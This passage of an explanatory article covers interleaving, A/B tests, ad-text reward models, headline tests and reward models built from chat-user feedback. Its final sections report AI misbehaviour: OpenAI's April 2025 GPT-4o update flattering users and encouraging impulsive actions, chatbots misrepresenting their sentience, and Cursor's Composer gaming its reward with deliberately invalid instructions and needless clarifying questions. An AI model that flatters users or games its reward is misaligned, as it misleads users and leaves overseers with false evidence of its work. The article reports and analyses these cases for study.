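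Chapelle, Joachims and colleagues (2012), in *Large-Scale Validation and Analysis of Interleaved Search Evaluation*, tested whether this method picks the right winner. On the search engine of arXiv, an online archive of scientific papers, they compared versions whose order of quality they knew because they had deliberately made some worse. Interleaving got all six orderings right. They also tried ten absolute measures, such as clicks per query, on users who each saw one version, but none got the orderings right consistently. According to Oosterhuis, the study covered three search engines and found that interleaving needed fewer searches than an A/B test.

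Interleaving did better because it compared the two rankings on the same user and query. Randomisation can't explain the difference, since both designs randomised what users saw.

### Why interleaving needs fewer searches

Some users and queries produce many more clicks than others. In an A/B test this variation adds noise, but in an interleaved list it affects both rankings alike and largely cancels out.

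*Theoretical Analysis on the Efficiency of Interleaved Comparisons* (Iizuka, Morita and Kato, 2023) identifies another advantage, which arises when users leave after finding what they want. It analyses a simplified form of interleaving, where a coin toss at each rank picks the item from ranking A or ranking B. The model treats all users alike, so it excludes the advantage described above. If relevance doesn't affect how far users read, interleaving and A/B testing are equally efficient in this model. If good results make users leave sooner, interleaving is more efficient, because a user who clicks a good item from A is less likely to go on to click one from B.

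Suppose ranking A's items are relevant 50% of the time and ranking B's 40%, and users notice an item with probability 1/(1 + x), where x is the relevance of the better ranking on the page. In an A/B test, users click 33.3% of A's items and 28.6% of B's. In a merged list, A's rate stays the same, but B's falls to 26.7% because A's items lead more users to leave before noticing B's. The gap grows from 4.8 percentage points to 6.7, which roughly halves the number of searches needed to detect it.

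The gain from interleaving is larger if users leave more readily. In the extreme case, every user clicks one good result and leaves. Both rankings then get one click per search in an A/B test and appear equally good, but interleaving can still show which ranking supplies the click more often. Iizuka and colleagues cite experiments in which interleaving was 10 to 100 times as efficient as A/B testing.

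### When interleaving picks the wrong winner

Oosterhuis proved that team-draft interleaving can favour the ranking that would get fewer clicks, however many searches it uses. In his example, engine 1 ranks three documents in the order A, B, C, and engine 2 ranks them B, C, A. Users always notice the document at rank 1, and they notice the one at rank 2 in 90% of searches and the one at rank 3 in 80%. When they notice a document, they click it 10% of the time if it is A, never if it is B and always if it is C.

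Engine 1's own list gets 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.90 clicks per search. Engine 2's list gets 0.9 + 0.08 = 0.98, because it puts the useful document C one rank higher. But in every merged list, A and B fill the first two ranks and C comes third. A coin toss decides which engine gets credit for C, while engine 1 always gets credit for A. As a result, engine 1 wins 42% of searches, engine 2 wins 36%, and the rest are ties. An A/B test would eventually find the right winner because users would see each engine's list unmerged.

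Oosterhuis gives similar examples for two other kinds of interleaving. Earlier researchers had called these methods unbiased, but in a weaker sense, for example that neither ranking wins when all documents are equally relevant.

To see how often such errors occur, he simulated 1,000 comparisons between pairs of rankers, with three million queries each. Every interleaving method picked the wrong winner in at least 2.2% of the comparisons, mostly where the click rates differed by less than 1%. A difference of 1% can still matter to a large search engine. The simulated users all followed the same click model, so the error rate could be higher or lower in practice. Experiments with real users have been too small to settle this. Chapelle and colleagues, for example, compared at most six rankers on any search engine.

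Oosterhuis also proposes a method, LogOpt, to avoid the bias. It randomises which rankings users see and corrects the clicks by inverse propensity weighting. It chooses the probability of showing each ranking to make the weighted estimate as precise as possible. In simulations, its error fell below that of interleaving after about 2,000 queries. On one dataset it needed about half as much data as an A/B test, but on another its advantage was less clear. Unlike an A/B test, LogOpt requires a good estimate of how often users notice the result at each rank.

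### From clicks to bookings

Clicks are plentiful on a travel site, but bookings matter more. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) report in *Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking* that Airbnb's users generally travel only twice a year and may search for days before they book, so an A/B test takes weeks. The company uses interleaving to decide which new rankers to A/B test.

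Airbnb's version tosses the coin once per list instead of once per round. If the two rankers pick different listings in a round, the listings form a pair, and a booking of either one is credited to the ranker that picked it. If both pick the same listing, it goes on the list and neither ranker gets credit for it. Users often see a listing several times before they book it, so the system credits the booking to every search in which the listing appeared.

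Zhang and colleagues found 29 rankers that had been tested with both interleaving and an A/B test, with little or no change in between. The two methods agreed on whether the ranker was better or worse in 82% of cases, and their estimates had a correlation of 0.6. With so few cases, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about two thirds to over 90%, and noise in the A/B tests may explain some of the disagreements. Interleaving needed about one fiftieth of the traffic that A/B tests did. For a ranker that moved a random listing to the top, the A/B test took weeks to finish, while interleaving detected the harm from one day's data on a fraction of the traffic. Amazon had earlier reported a 60-fold saving, based on ten tests.

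One of the disagreements illustrates a drawback of presenting options side by side. A new ranker traded some booking probability for a second objective. It had no effect on bookings in the A/B test but did much worse than the old ranker in interleaving. Users who saw only the new ranker's results booked from them readily, but in a merged list the old ranker's listings looked more attractive. This resembles the earlier salary experiment, in which people valued two programmers differently depending on whether they saw both. Airbnb would show users only one ranker's results after a launch, so the A/B test is the better guide here.

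To avoid mixing the lists, Airbnb also makes the comparison behind the scenes. Chance assigns each user to one ranker, and for every search the system also computes the list that the other ranker would have shown. If the user books a listing that the displayed ranker had placed higher, that ranker earns a gain of

1 − γ^(d − 2)

where d is the difference between the listing's two ranks. Differences of two ranks or less earn nothing. With γ = 0.9, one of the values Zhang and colleagues tried, a listing at rank 2 instead of rank 9 earns 1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41. The analyst then compares the average gains of the two groups of users.

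Across 30 experiments, Airbnb's main measure of this kind had a correlation of 0.65 with A/B results and needed about one fifteenth of the traffic. It can unfairly favour a ranker that makes better use of a user's recent behaviour, because that ranker's hidden list can draw on clicks the user has just made on the other ranker's displayed list.

These experiments are also relevant to Oosterhuis's example, in which interleaving missed a shift of one rank. Interleaving agreed slightly better with A/B tests when it ignored differences of up to two ranks (a correlation of 0.66) than when it ignored differences of only one (0.64). Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that small shifts matter little in practice. The difference between the correlations is too small to confirm this, and Airbnb's results may not apply to a search engine where most users click one of the first few links.

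### Learning to write advertisements from matched pairs

The designs so far are for choosing between existing rankings. A company can also train a reward model on past comparisons and use it to improve new text. Meta did this for a tool that suggests variations on advertisers' wording. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting language model, AdLlama.

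The training data came from an older feature that let advertisers submit several texts for one advertisement. The researchers paired texts that had appeared with the same image, title and targeting criteria, and counted the one with the higher click rate as the winner. Each text had at least 2,000 views. They trained a Bradley–Terry reward model on about seven million of these pairs, then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to write texts that scored higher.

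They also trained a reward model on single texts labelled with their click rates, and report that it was worse at ordering similar texts. One likely reason is that a click rate depends on the image, the product and the audience as well as the wording. A dull text for a popular restaurant may get more clicks than a lively text for an accountant. Pairing texts from the same advertisement removes most of this variation.

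Even so, the pairwise reward model picked the winner of unseen pairs only about 57% of the time. Noisy labels probably explain part of the shortfall. If two texts had true click rates of 3.1% and 3.3% and 2,000 views each, the better one would get more clicks only about 64% of the time, so even a perfect model would often appear wrong.

With too much training, the language model began to write irrelevant or repetitive text while its reward scores kept rising. Jiang and colleagues used a small set of human judgements and a second reward model, trained on different data, to choose a version from before this decline. They also penalised length, because the model's texts tended to be too long.

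A ten-week trial in early 2024 randomly assigned 34,849 advertisers in the United States to a tool that used either AdLlama or an earlier model trained to imitate a curated set of advertisements. Advertisers with AdLlama had a click rate of about 3.3%, compared with 3.1% for the others, a relative increase of 6.7% (p = 0.0296). The confidence interval for this increase is wide, from roughly 0.7% to 13%. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more text variations. Because advertisers could edit or ignore the suggestions, the trial measured the effect of giving them a better tool, not of replacing one text with another.

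The result is good evidence that training on performance data improved the tool. It does not show whether pairs are better than single click rates, because the imitation model had learned from neither. Testing this would require a third group of advertisers, using a model trained like AdLlama but with a reward model based on single click rates.

### Uneven delivery in advertising tests

AdLlama's training pairs were matched but not fully randomised. Both texts in a pair had the same targeting criteria, but Meta's delivery system determined which eligible users saw which text. The feature was designed to find the text that engaged its audience best, not to show both texts to the same mix of people. Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference in click rates directly to the text, which is justified only if the audiences were similar.

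Suppose text B gets more clicks than text A from both frequent and occasional clickers, but the delivery system shows A mostly to frequent clickers.

| | Frequent clickers | Occasional clickers | Share of views by frequent clickers | Overall click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Text A** | 5% | 1% | 80% | 4.2% |
| **Text B** | 6% | 1.5% | 40% | 3.3% |

A reward model would learn that A is better, although everyone prefers B. Pairing doesn't help, because the two texts have different audiences.

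Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, describe this problem in the A/B tests that advertising platforms offer. A platform may randomly divide users into a group eligible for advertisement A and a group eligible for B. Its algorithm then shows each advertisement to the most promising users in its group, who may be different kinds of people for A and B. Comparing click rates among those who saw each advertisement therefore mixes the effects of content and targeting. The paper discusses testing tools, not the feature that supplied AdLlama's pairs, but the same reasoning applies wherever an algorithm chooses a separate audience for each text.

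The imbalance is common in practice. Moakler, Gordon and Hill (2025), in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, examined 181,890 of Meta's A/B tests and found clear differences between the audiences. They found no meaningful imbalance in 3,204 lift tests, the trials with a control group described earlier. Some campaign settings made the audiences in A/B tests more alike, but none guaranteed a match.

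An uneven A/B test can still be useful to an advertiser who will keep using the same platform and only wants to know which advertisement gets more clicks under that platform's delivery system. The American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data* (2025), a summary of Braun and Schwartz's study, objects to presenting the results of these tests as if they came from balanced experiments, not to the tests themselves. If text A won because the system found it a better audience, it might lose on a poster or in an email that goes to everyone.

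How much the imbalance harms a reward model depends on whether it is correlated with the wording. If delivery favours one text for reasons unrelated to its words, the errors partly average out over millions of pairs. But if the system regularly sends texts with questions or discount offers to people who click a lot, the reward model will overvalue those features. Meta could check this by assigning a small share of views at random and testing the reward model on them.

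### Learning from headline experiments

The news site Upworthy ran tests without this problem. It wrote several headlines for an article, showed each visitor one at random, and recorded how many people saw and clicked each headline. The public archive of these tests contains 32,487 experiments from January 2013 to April 2015. A fault disrupted the randomisation for about half a year, so researchers usually leave out the tests from that period.

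Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, trained language models on headline tests from before October 2014 and tried to predict the results of later ones. They kept only headlines that had appeared with the same image and opening paragraph. From each later test, they took the pair of headlines with the clearest difference in click rate, if that difference was statistically significant, which gave 2,892 pairs. They also measured how often each model picked the winner among all the headlines for an article, about four on average.

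The main models all started from the same language model, Qwen3-8B, and were trained on the same experiments, but their training used the clicks in different ways.

| Training method | Correct on pairs | Picked the top headline |
|---|---|---|
| **Predict each headline's click rate, relative to the article's average** | 82.7% | 43.4% |
| **Pick the winner of two headlines** | 85.5% | 45.4% |
| **Predict each headline's share when shown together** | 86.5% | 46.1% |
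| **Predict the number of clicks on each headline, allowing for the article's appeal** | 87.4% | 47.0% |

The last method reads one headline at a time, yet it did about as well as the methods that compare headlines directly. Jung and An's main comparison rules out an advantage of more than two points over the method based on shares, but not a smaller one. The method works because it gives each article its own term:

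P(click) = σ(a + h)

Here a is the appeal of the article, h is the appeal of the headline, and σ is the S-shaped function from the Bradley–Terry model. When click rates are low, σ(a + h) is close to e^a × e^h, so the ratio between two headlines' click rates is about e^(h₁ − h₂), and the article's appeal cancels out. If one article's headlines get click rates of 2.0% and 1.6%, and another's get 0.5% and 0.4%, the model learns the same difference from both, even though the weaker headline of the first article has a much higher click rate than the stronger headline of the second.

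A model can therefore learn from single outcomes almost as well as from pairs if people were shown options at random and the training removes whatever the options have in common. In the AdLlama study, the reward model trained on single click rates may have done worse because its training didn't adjust for the appeal of each advertisement, not because it lacked pairs. Retraining it with a separate term for each advertisement would show which explanation is right.

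Models trained on clicks also picked winners much more accurately than models that were only prompted. Without training on the archive, Qwen3-8B picked the winner 53.7% of the time, barely better than chance, and Anthropic's much more capable Claude Opus 5.5 did so 72.1% of the time. A model with only 0.6 billion parameters, trained on the clicks, beat every leading model that Jung and An prompted without training.

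In one pair, both untrained models preferred a headline about Batman that ended with "What gives?". 0.27% of visitors clicked it, compared with 1.20% for "She says this superhero has a mental illness and I agree." Jung and An chose this example because the untrained models got it wrong, but the untrained Qwen model also favoured headlines phrased as questions more generally, even though they get fewer clicks.

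That finding is about question headlines as a whole and does not isolate the effect of adding a question mark. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) found 417 two-headline tests in the archive in which exactly one headline was a question. The questions may also be shorter or reveal less of the story, and the measured effect includes any such differences.

The accuracy of over 85% also overstates how well the models would help an editor, because it comes from pairs with clear winners, and a third of the later experiments contained no such pair. When the models chose among all the headlines for an article, they were right less than half the time, compared with about a quarter of the time for guessing. Noise explains part of the shortfall. In the two-headline tests that *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* used, a headline typically had about 3,200 views. With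 that many views, a headline with a true click rate of 1.2% would beat one with 1.0% only about 78% of the time, so the recorded winner is often not the best headline. To show that the answer is seldom obvious to people either, *LOLA* (2024) asked participants to choose the catchier of two headlines with significantly different click rates.

All the test articles came from the same site as the training data and from within about seven months of it. Readers elsewhere may respond to other kinds of headline, and Upworthy's own readers may since have tired of its style. A click also doesn't show that the reader was glad to have read the article, since people can dislike clickbait and still click on it.

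Jung and An tried the same approach on three other kinds of behaviour. Training on likes improved predictions for 200 new short videos by 20 percentage points over prompting. For clicks on news articles, the trained model only matched a prompted model that had the reader's history. For the time people spent watching videos, no model that used only text did much better than chance. These datasets came from ordinary logs, in which recommendation systems influenced who saw each item, so the weaker results could be due to confounding or to how little a short text reveals about a video.

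## Feedback from users of chat assistants

Upworthy counted everyone who saw a headline, so a visitor who didn't click was as informative as one who did. But a chat assistant user can find an answer useful and leave without reacting. Companies have to work with the reactions that some users give, which are mainly of four kinds.

| Signal | Who supplies it | What chance decides | What is missing |
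|---|---|---|---|
| **Side-by-side choice** | Users who agree to pick one of two answers | Which answers appear, and often their order | The choices of users who skip the question, and how good either answer is |
| **Thumbs-up or thumbs-down** | Users who bother to press a button | Only the wording the model happens to produce | Everyone else's opinion, and any alternative answer |
| **Copying** | Users who want the text somewhere else | Only the wording the model happens to produce | Whether people who didn't copy the answer disliked it |
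| **Remark in the next message** | Users who carry on and comment | Only the wording the model happens to produce | The reactions of users who leave or change the subject |

A language model's wording is partly random, so two users who send the same question may get different answers, as in a small randomised experiment. But few users send exactly the same question, and users choose whether to give feedback.

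A company can also compare any of these signals in an A/B test. The groups then contain similar users, but the users who react may still differ between groups. If one version ends its answers by asking for feedback, it may collect thumbs-ups from satisfied users who would otherwise have stayed silent. That version would then look better than the other even if its answers were no better.

### Silence as missing data

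In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) measured how rarely users comment on an assistant's answers. They sampled 10,000 exchanges from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chat assistants, and had a language model classify what the user wrote after each answer. The model labelled 17% of these messages as critical, 1% as approving and 82% as showing no clear reaction. The researchers then read a sample themselves and found that about 86% of the messages with no clear reaction were new requests unrelated to the previous answer.

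If an analyst ignores the silent users, the approval rate is 1 in 18, or about 6%. If silence counts as approval, it is 83%. Without further assumptions, the share of satisfied users could be anywhere from 1% to 83%, even if every comment is sincere. If 80% of users are satisfied, one in 80 of them expresses approval, and 85% of dissatisfied users complain. If only 40% are satisfied, one in 40 of them expresses approval, and 28% of dissatisfied users complain. Both populations produce the same log. The figures also leave out everyone who stopped writing after an answer.

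*Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) examined 67 episodes in which people asked an assistant for help buying something. In 49 of them, the user wrote nothing more about the purchase. Only one user rejected an option the assistant had suggested, but the log doesn't show whether the others followed the advice, ignored it or bought something else. Conversation length is also a poor guide to the amount of feedback. Of the 23 conversations with at least two messages from the user, five had no follow-up about the purchase.

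Passive measurements can provide evidence about the preferences of users who give no explicit feedback. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) added mouse movements and gaze to a reward model, and these signals mattered more to its predictions than the length of the answer, which is often the most important feature. But a user may look at an answer for a long time because it is interesting or because it is confusing. The model still needed users' stated preferences to learn how the signals related to preference.

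### Satisfaction and the habit of copying

People often copy an answer to a factual question into a document, but they seldom copy a reply in casual conversation, however much they enjoy it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, try to correct for this difference. In their model, a user copies an answer only if the user both likes it and is inclined to copy. If these two things are independent once the prompt and answer x are known, then

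P(copy | x) = s(x) × t(x)

where s(x) is the chance that the user is satisfied and t(x) is the chance that the user is inclined to copy.

The log records only how often users copy answers, which is the product of the chance that a user is satisfied and the chance that a satisfied user copies. It can't separate the two. Suppose users copy 40% of factual answers and 5% of conversational ones. Perhaps 80% of users are satisfied with both kinds, but satisfied users copy half of the factual answers and only one in 16 of the conversational ones. Or perhaps satisfied users copy half of both kinds, but only 10% of users are satisfied with the conversational answers. If the first explanation is correct, a reward model based on the second would discourage good conversational answers.

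Clicks have the same problem, but a search engine can separate the chance that a user notices a document from the chance that they find it relevant by moving the document to another rank. In the copying model, both chances depend on the same text, so they can't be separated this way.

Wang and colleagues' method, ImplicitRM, trains two small networks on the same language model's representation of the text. One predicts satisfaction and the other predicts the inclination to copy. A copied answer counts as satisfying. An uncopied answer counts as partly satisfying, with a weight equal to the estimated chance that the user liked it but wasn't inclined to copy:

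weight = s(x) × (1 − t(x)) / (1 − s(x) × t(x))

The method retrains both networks using these weights, recalculates the weights, and repeats.

For the factual answers, suppose the current estimates are s = 0.8 and t = 0.5. An uncopied answer then gets a weight of 0.4 / 0.6, or 67%. The average over all factual answers is 40% × 1 + 60% × 0.67 = 80%, which equals the current estimate of s. If the networks instead start from s = 0.5 and t = 0.8, the weight is 17% and the average is 50%. Both pairs of estimates reproduce their own value of s and fit the observed copy rate of 40% exactly.

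Wang and colleagues prove that their training objective is unbiased if the estimated weights equal the true probabilities. The theorem therefore assumes that the method has already divided the copy rate correctly between satisfaction and habit, but the log can't determine that division. The formulas are also symmetrical, and the two networks have the same structure, so swapping the networks would fit the data equally well.

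An extra assumption could separate the two chances. The simplest is that satisfied users are equally likely to copy any answer. Copy rates would then rank answers correctly, but this assumption rules out the difference between facts and conversation that the method was meant to handle. A more plausible assumption is that the inclination to copy depends on the prompt, not the answer. If the assistant then showed two answers to the same prompt at random, the ratio of their copy rates would equal the ratio of their satisfaction rates, but this would fail if people were more inclined to copy a tidy table than a paragraph with the same content. The company could also ask a random sample of users whether they were satisfied, although some wouldn't reply.

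### Tests with simulated copying

Wang and colleagues tested ImplicitRM on three datasets whose answers already had quality ratings. They split the ratings at the median into good and bad, then simulated which of the good answers users would copy. They trained the reward models on this simulated copying and compared the models' predictions with the original labels on unseen answers. The table shows R², the share of variation in the labels that each model explained.

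| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Count every uncopied answer as bad** | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| **Best earlier correction** | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| **ImplicitRM** | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

ImplicitRM had the highest R² on all three datasets, although some earlier methods had a smaller average error on the first two. Its advantage was largest when copies were rare. On UltraFeedback, its lead over the simplest method was about 0.65 when users copied 10% of good answers and about 0.10 when they copied 90%. Wang and colleagues also used the reward models to train a language model to refuse harmful requests. On the HarmBench safety test, a judge model rated 92.6% of the language model's answers safe with ImplicitRM, 90.6% with the best earlier correction and 83.8% with the simplest method.

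The simulation was easier than a real log because the researchers chose at random which good answers to leave uncopied. Every good answer therefore had the same chance of being copied, whatever its subject, so copy rates would have ranked the answers correctly without any correction for users' copying habits. Each text also had a fixed label, so the copy rate among clearly good texts would show how often satisfied users copy. The results are evidence that ImplicitRM can handle missing copies, but they don't show that it can distinguish an answer people dislike from one they like but seldom copy.

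Wang and colleagues also assume that nobody copies an answer they dislike, though a user might do so by mistake or to show a colleague an error. An earlier paper by an overlapping team, *CausalRM* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, March 2026), proposes a method that corrects for noisy feedback. Such a correction is simple if the error rates are known. Suppose 80% of users are satisfied, and one in ten reactions is misleading among both satisfied and dissatisfied users. The log then shows 74% approval, and the analyst recovers the true rate as (0.74 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.8. Without information from outside the log, the analyst would have to guess the error rate or make assumptions that determine it.

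### A reward model trained on users' remarks

A user who writes "You forgot the second half of the question" gives clearer feedback than one who doesn't copy the answer. Peng and colleagues used such remarks to train a reward model, WildReward, without asking anyone to compare answers. Their work is the strongest evidence so far that ordinary conversation logs can replace preference pairs.

A language model, gpt-oss-120b, first sorted users' reactions in WildChat into five levels: rejection, correction of an error, no clear reaction, positive engagement, and satisfaction. Unclear messages were then relabelled as positive if they were close in meaning to a positive message within two turns, which added about 12,310 examples. Another 572 cases were corrected because users had complained about a justified refusal. Removing the remaining unclear reactions left about 186,000 examples.

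The four remaining levels have an order but no obvious distances between them, so WildReward learns the probability that a reaction is above each level. With the levels numbered from 1 to 4, its score is

score = 1 + P(level > 1) + P(level > 2) + P(level > 3)

If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6. This is the model's expected reaction level, so it is meaningful on its own, unlike a Bradley–Terry score.

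Peng and colleagues compared WildReward with eight conventional reward models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. For each test, the table shows the accuracy of the larger WildReward model, which has 8 billion parameters, and of the best conventional model.

| Test | WildReward | Best conventional model |
|---|---|---|
| **RewardBench** | 86.0% | 95.1% |
| **RM-Bench, easy** | 83.5% | 92.2% |
| **RM-Bench, normal** | 78.4% | 80.0% |
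| **RM-Bench, hard** | 69.7% | 62.8% |
| **PPE, human preference** | 62.5% | 64.6% |
| **PPE, correctness** | 65.6% | 64.4% |
| **JudgeBench** | 66.0% | 70.2% |

WildReward was the best model on two of the seven tests and well behind on two others. Its largest lead was on the hard part of RM-Bench, where length and style often mislead reward models. Peng and colleagues suggest that users complain about long answers that are wrong, so the log contains the examples a model needs to learn to distinguish length from correctness.

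Online training with WildReward's scores raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model's average on six tests from 58.1% to 62.6%, compared with 60.4% when the scores came from ArmoRM, a conventional reward model. Offline training with WildReward's scores raised the average to only 58.6%. On Arena Hard, a test of open-ended answers, online training with WildReward raised the model's score from 55.7% to 63.5%.

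The variety of users mattered as well as the amount of data. Peng and colleagues built pairs of equally sized datasets, one drawn from ten times as many users as the other, and the models trained on data from more users consistently did better. This gives a company with millions of users an advantage over one that relies on a few dozen hired annotators.

### Whether the benchmarks would reveal confounding

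The benchmark labels didn't come from WildChat users, so a reward model that had learned only those users' quirks should have done badly. These tests are therefore more convincing than a test on further reactions from the same log, though they can't detect every kind of confounding.

Suppose programmers usually comment when code fails, while people who ask for stories usually comment when they are pleased. A reward model trained on their comments would learn to score stories higher than code, even if the assistant were equally good at both. Most of the benchmarks and the Llama experiment compare answers to the same prompt. The bonus for stories would be the same for each of those answers, so it couldn't lower the model's accuracy on those benchmarks and would do equally little harm in the Llama experiment. It would matter if a company used one minimum score for all prompts, or used average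 scores to decide which topics its assistant needed to improve on.

Peng and colleagues tested whether scores are comparable across prompts, using 948 reactions from a separate part of WildChat. They measured the chance that an answer with a positive reaction scored higher than one with a negative reaction, and WildReward did clearly better than the conventional models. However, a model could also improve its result on this test by giving stories a bonus regardless of quality. If half the answers were code and half were stories, and 30% of reactions to code were positive compared with 70% for stories, a model that scored every story above every piece of code would get 0.70, even if its scores did not reflect quality at all. Random scoring would get 0.5.

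Confounding with users' tastes wouldn't cancel in the same way. If experts wrote most of the positive remarks, WildReward might learn to reward jargon in every answer. The test of human preference is the most likely to reveal such a problem, and WildReward did about as well on it as the other models. This result is reassuring only if the people whose preferences the test uses differ from WildChat's users.

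Some of the labels may also reflect gpt-oss-120b's judgement rather than the users'. When a user's reaction was unclear, the model's instructions allowed it to assess the answer itself and label the reaction positive if the answer was good, or a rejection if it was poor. The experiments don't separate these labels from the ones based on what users wrote, so part of WildReward's success may come from the model's own assessments of the answers. Training on labels produced without this option would show how much the users' remarks contribute on their own.

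The corrected refusals made up only about 0.3% of the examples, but without the correction, the smaller WildReward model's accuracy fell from 90.4% to 28.5% on prompts where the assistant should refuse and rose from 72.0% to 97.0% on prompts where it should help. The uncorrected labels presumably matched what users wanted, since those users had complained about being refused. The researchers changed the labels because they believed the assistant had been right to refuse.

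### Votes on public comparison sites

Chatbot Arena pairs models randomly and anonymously, which avoids some of these problems because neither model gets easier questions or benefits from its reputation. But visitors decide for themselves whether to take part, and they also choose the prompts.

An analyst can partly correct for the choice of prompts by reweighting them, because the site records them. Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of votes on programming and 45% of votes on everything else. If programming makes up 60% of the site's prompts, A wins 54% of votes overall. On a service where programming makes up 20% of prompts, A would win 48%, so B would be the better choice. The analyst can't make the same correction for visitors' expertise or patience unless the site records those too.

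Visitors also decide whether to vote after they have seen the answers, and randomising the models doesn't correct for the bias this can cause. Suppose A is better in 40% of cases and B in 60%. A's advantages, such as attractive formatting, are easy to see, so visitors vote half the time when A is better. B's advantages, such as getting a date right, take effort to check, so visitors vote only 20% of the time when B is better. A then gets 20 votes for every 12 that B gets, or 62.5% of the votes. A site could estimate the size of this bias by encouraging a random sample of visitors to vote on every pair and comparing their votes with those of other visitors.

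Even if everyone voted, a reward model trained on the votes could still learn the length and style cues described earlier. People also vote soon after reading, often before they have used the advice or run the code.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more flattering. OpenAI reported that it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update on April 28.

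In OpenAI's early assessment, several changes contributed to the flattery, including the new reward signal based on thumbs data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. The company also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. It made the changes at once and didn't report a test of the thumbs signal alone, so the episode doesn't show how much of the flattery that signal caused.

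An A/B test before the release hadn't revealed the problem. The small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, and OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update based on the other results, a decision it later called wrong.

Random assignment makes confounding an unlikely explanation for the A/B result. Users probably did prefer the flattering model, at least in the short term. Randomisation can show which version users choose now, but not whether it is good for them. Someone who asks whether to quit their job may be pleased to be told it would be brave, and only find out months later whether it was a good decision.

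OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and said the company would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. A randomised test can measure long-term satisfaction if it lasts long enough. For example, the company could randomly assign users to different versions for several months and then ask whether they regretted following the assistant's advice. Someone would still have to decide which outcomes count as good for the user.

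The time people spend with an assistant is a particularly doubtful measure. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) studied chat logs from participants, some of whom had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with chatbots within a few months. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. After the chatbot misrepresented its sentience, it was more than 50% longer. These messages didn't necessarily cause the longer conversations, because people who were already deeply involved may have been more likely to have such exchanges. But a company that used conversation length as a reward would still encourage whatever tends to occur in longer conversations.

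### Training on live feedback

Some companies now feed users' reactions back into training within hours. The coding tool Cursor did this first with Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. As Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explained in September 2025, the model has to learn when to stay silent as well as what to suggest. They give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the expected reward for a suggestion is

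0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing the suggestion is therefore worthwhile only if the user has more than a 25% chance of accepting it.

The model draws its suggestions partly at random, and training makes the ones that earned high rewards more likely. This works like a randomised experiment on single items, because chance decides which suggestion a programmer sees, and each programmer sees only one at a time. The calculation is valid only for suggestions from the current version of the model, so Cursor releases a new version, collects reactions to it and trains again. Releasing the model and gathering the data took 1.5 to 2 hours per round. Cursor could instead reweight older data, but this has the problems with extreme weights described earlier.

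The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so if the number of requests was the same, users accepted about as many suggestions as before. The improvement came mostly from leaving out suggestions users would have rejected.

Feedback on one answer at a time is noisier than a comparison. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open imitation of Cursor's approach. It notes that some popular training methods score several answers to the same prompt and compare them. A live user normally sees one answer and gives one verdict, so these methods don't apply, and the method used instead can have higher variance. The imitation doesn't test how well real feedback works, because its developers had too few users and used a language model to score the suggestions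 instead.

In March 2026 Cursor extended the approach to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the process in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. In a cycle of about five hours, Cursor collects billions of tokens from live use, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the model and checks it on a set of tests before release. In A/B tests, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Responses were also 10.3% faster, which may itself have made users happier. The two measures of satisfaction are close to what the model was trained to improve, so they show that training worked as intended but are weaker evidence that the code was better. Still, an edit that a programmer keeps is better evidence of usefulness than a thumbs-up given straight after reading.

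Composer also learned to avoid negative feedback by issuing invalid instructions on tasks it was likely to fail. It has to issue instructions in a set format to read files or run commands, and Cursor at first discarded examples in which these instructions were invalid. Suppose a hard task has a 30% chance of success, with a reward of 1 for success and −1 for failure. A real attempt has an expected reward of −0.4, while an invalid instruction avoids the penalty because the example is removed from the data. Cursor solved the problem by counting invalid instructions as failures.

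Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. These questions help when a request is ambiguous, but the share of responses with edits would have fallen sharply if Cursor hadn't noticed the trend and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that this kind of behaviour is easier to catch with live users than in a simulated test, because people trying to get work done object when the model doesn't help. This works only when the behaviour annoys users, and flattery went unnoticed in OpenAI's A/B test because users liked it.

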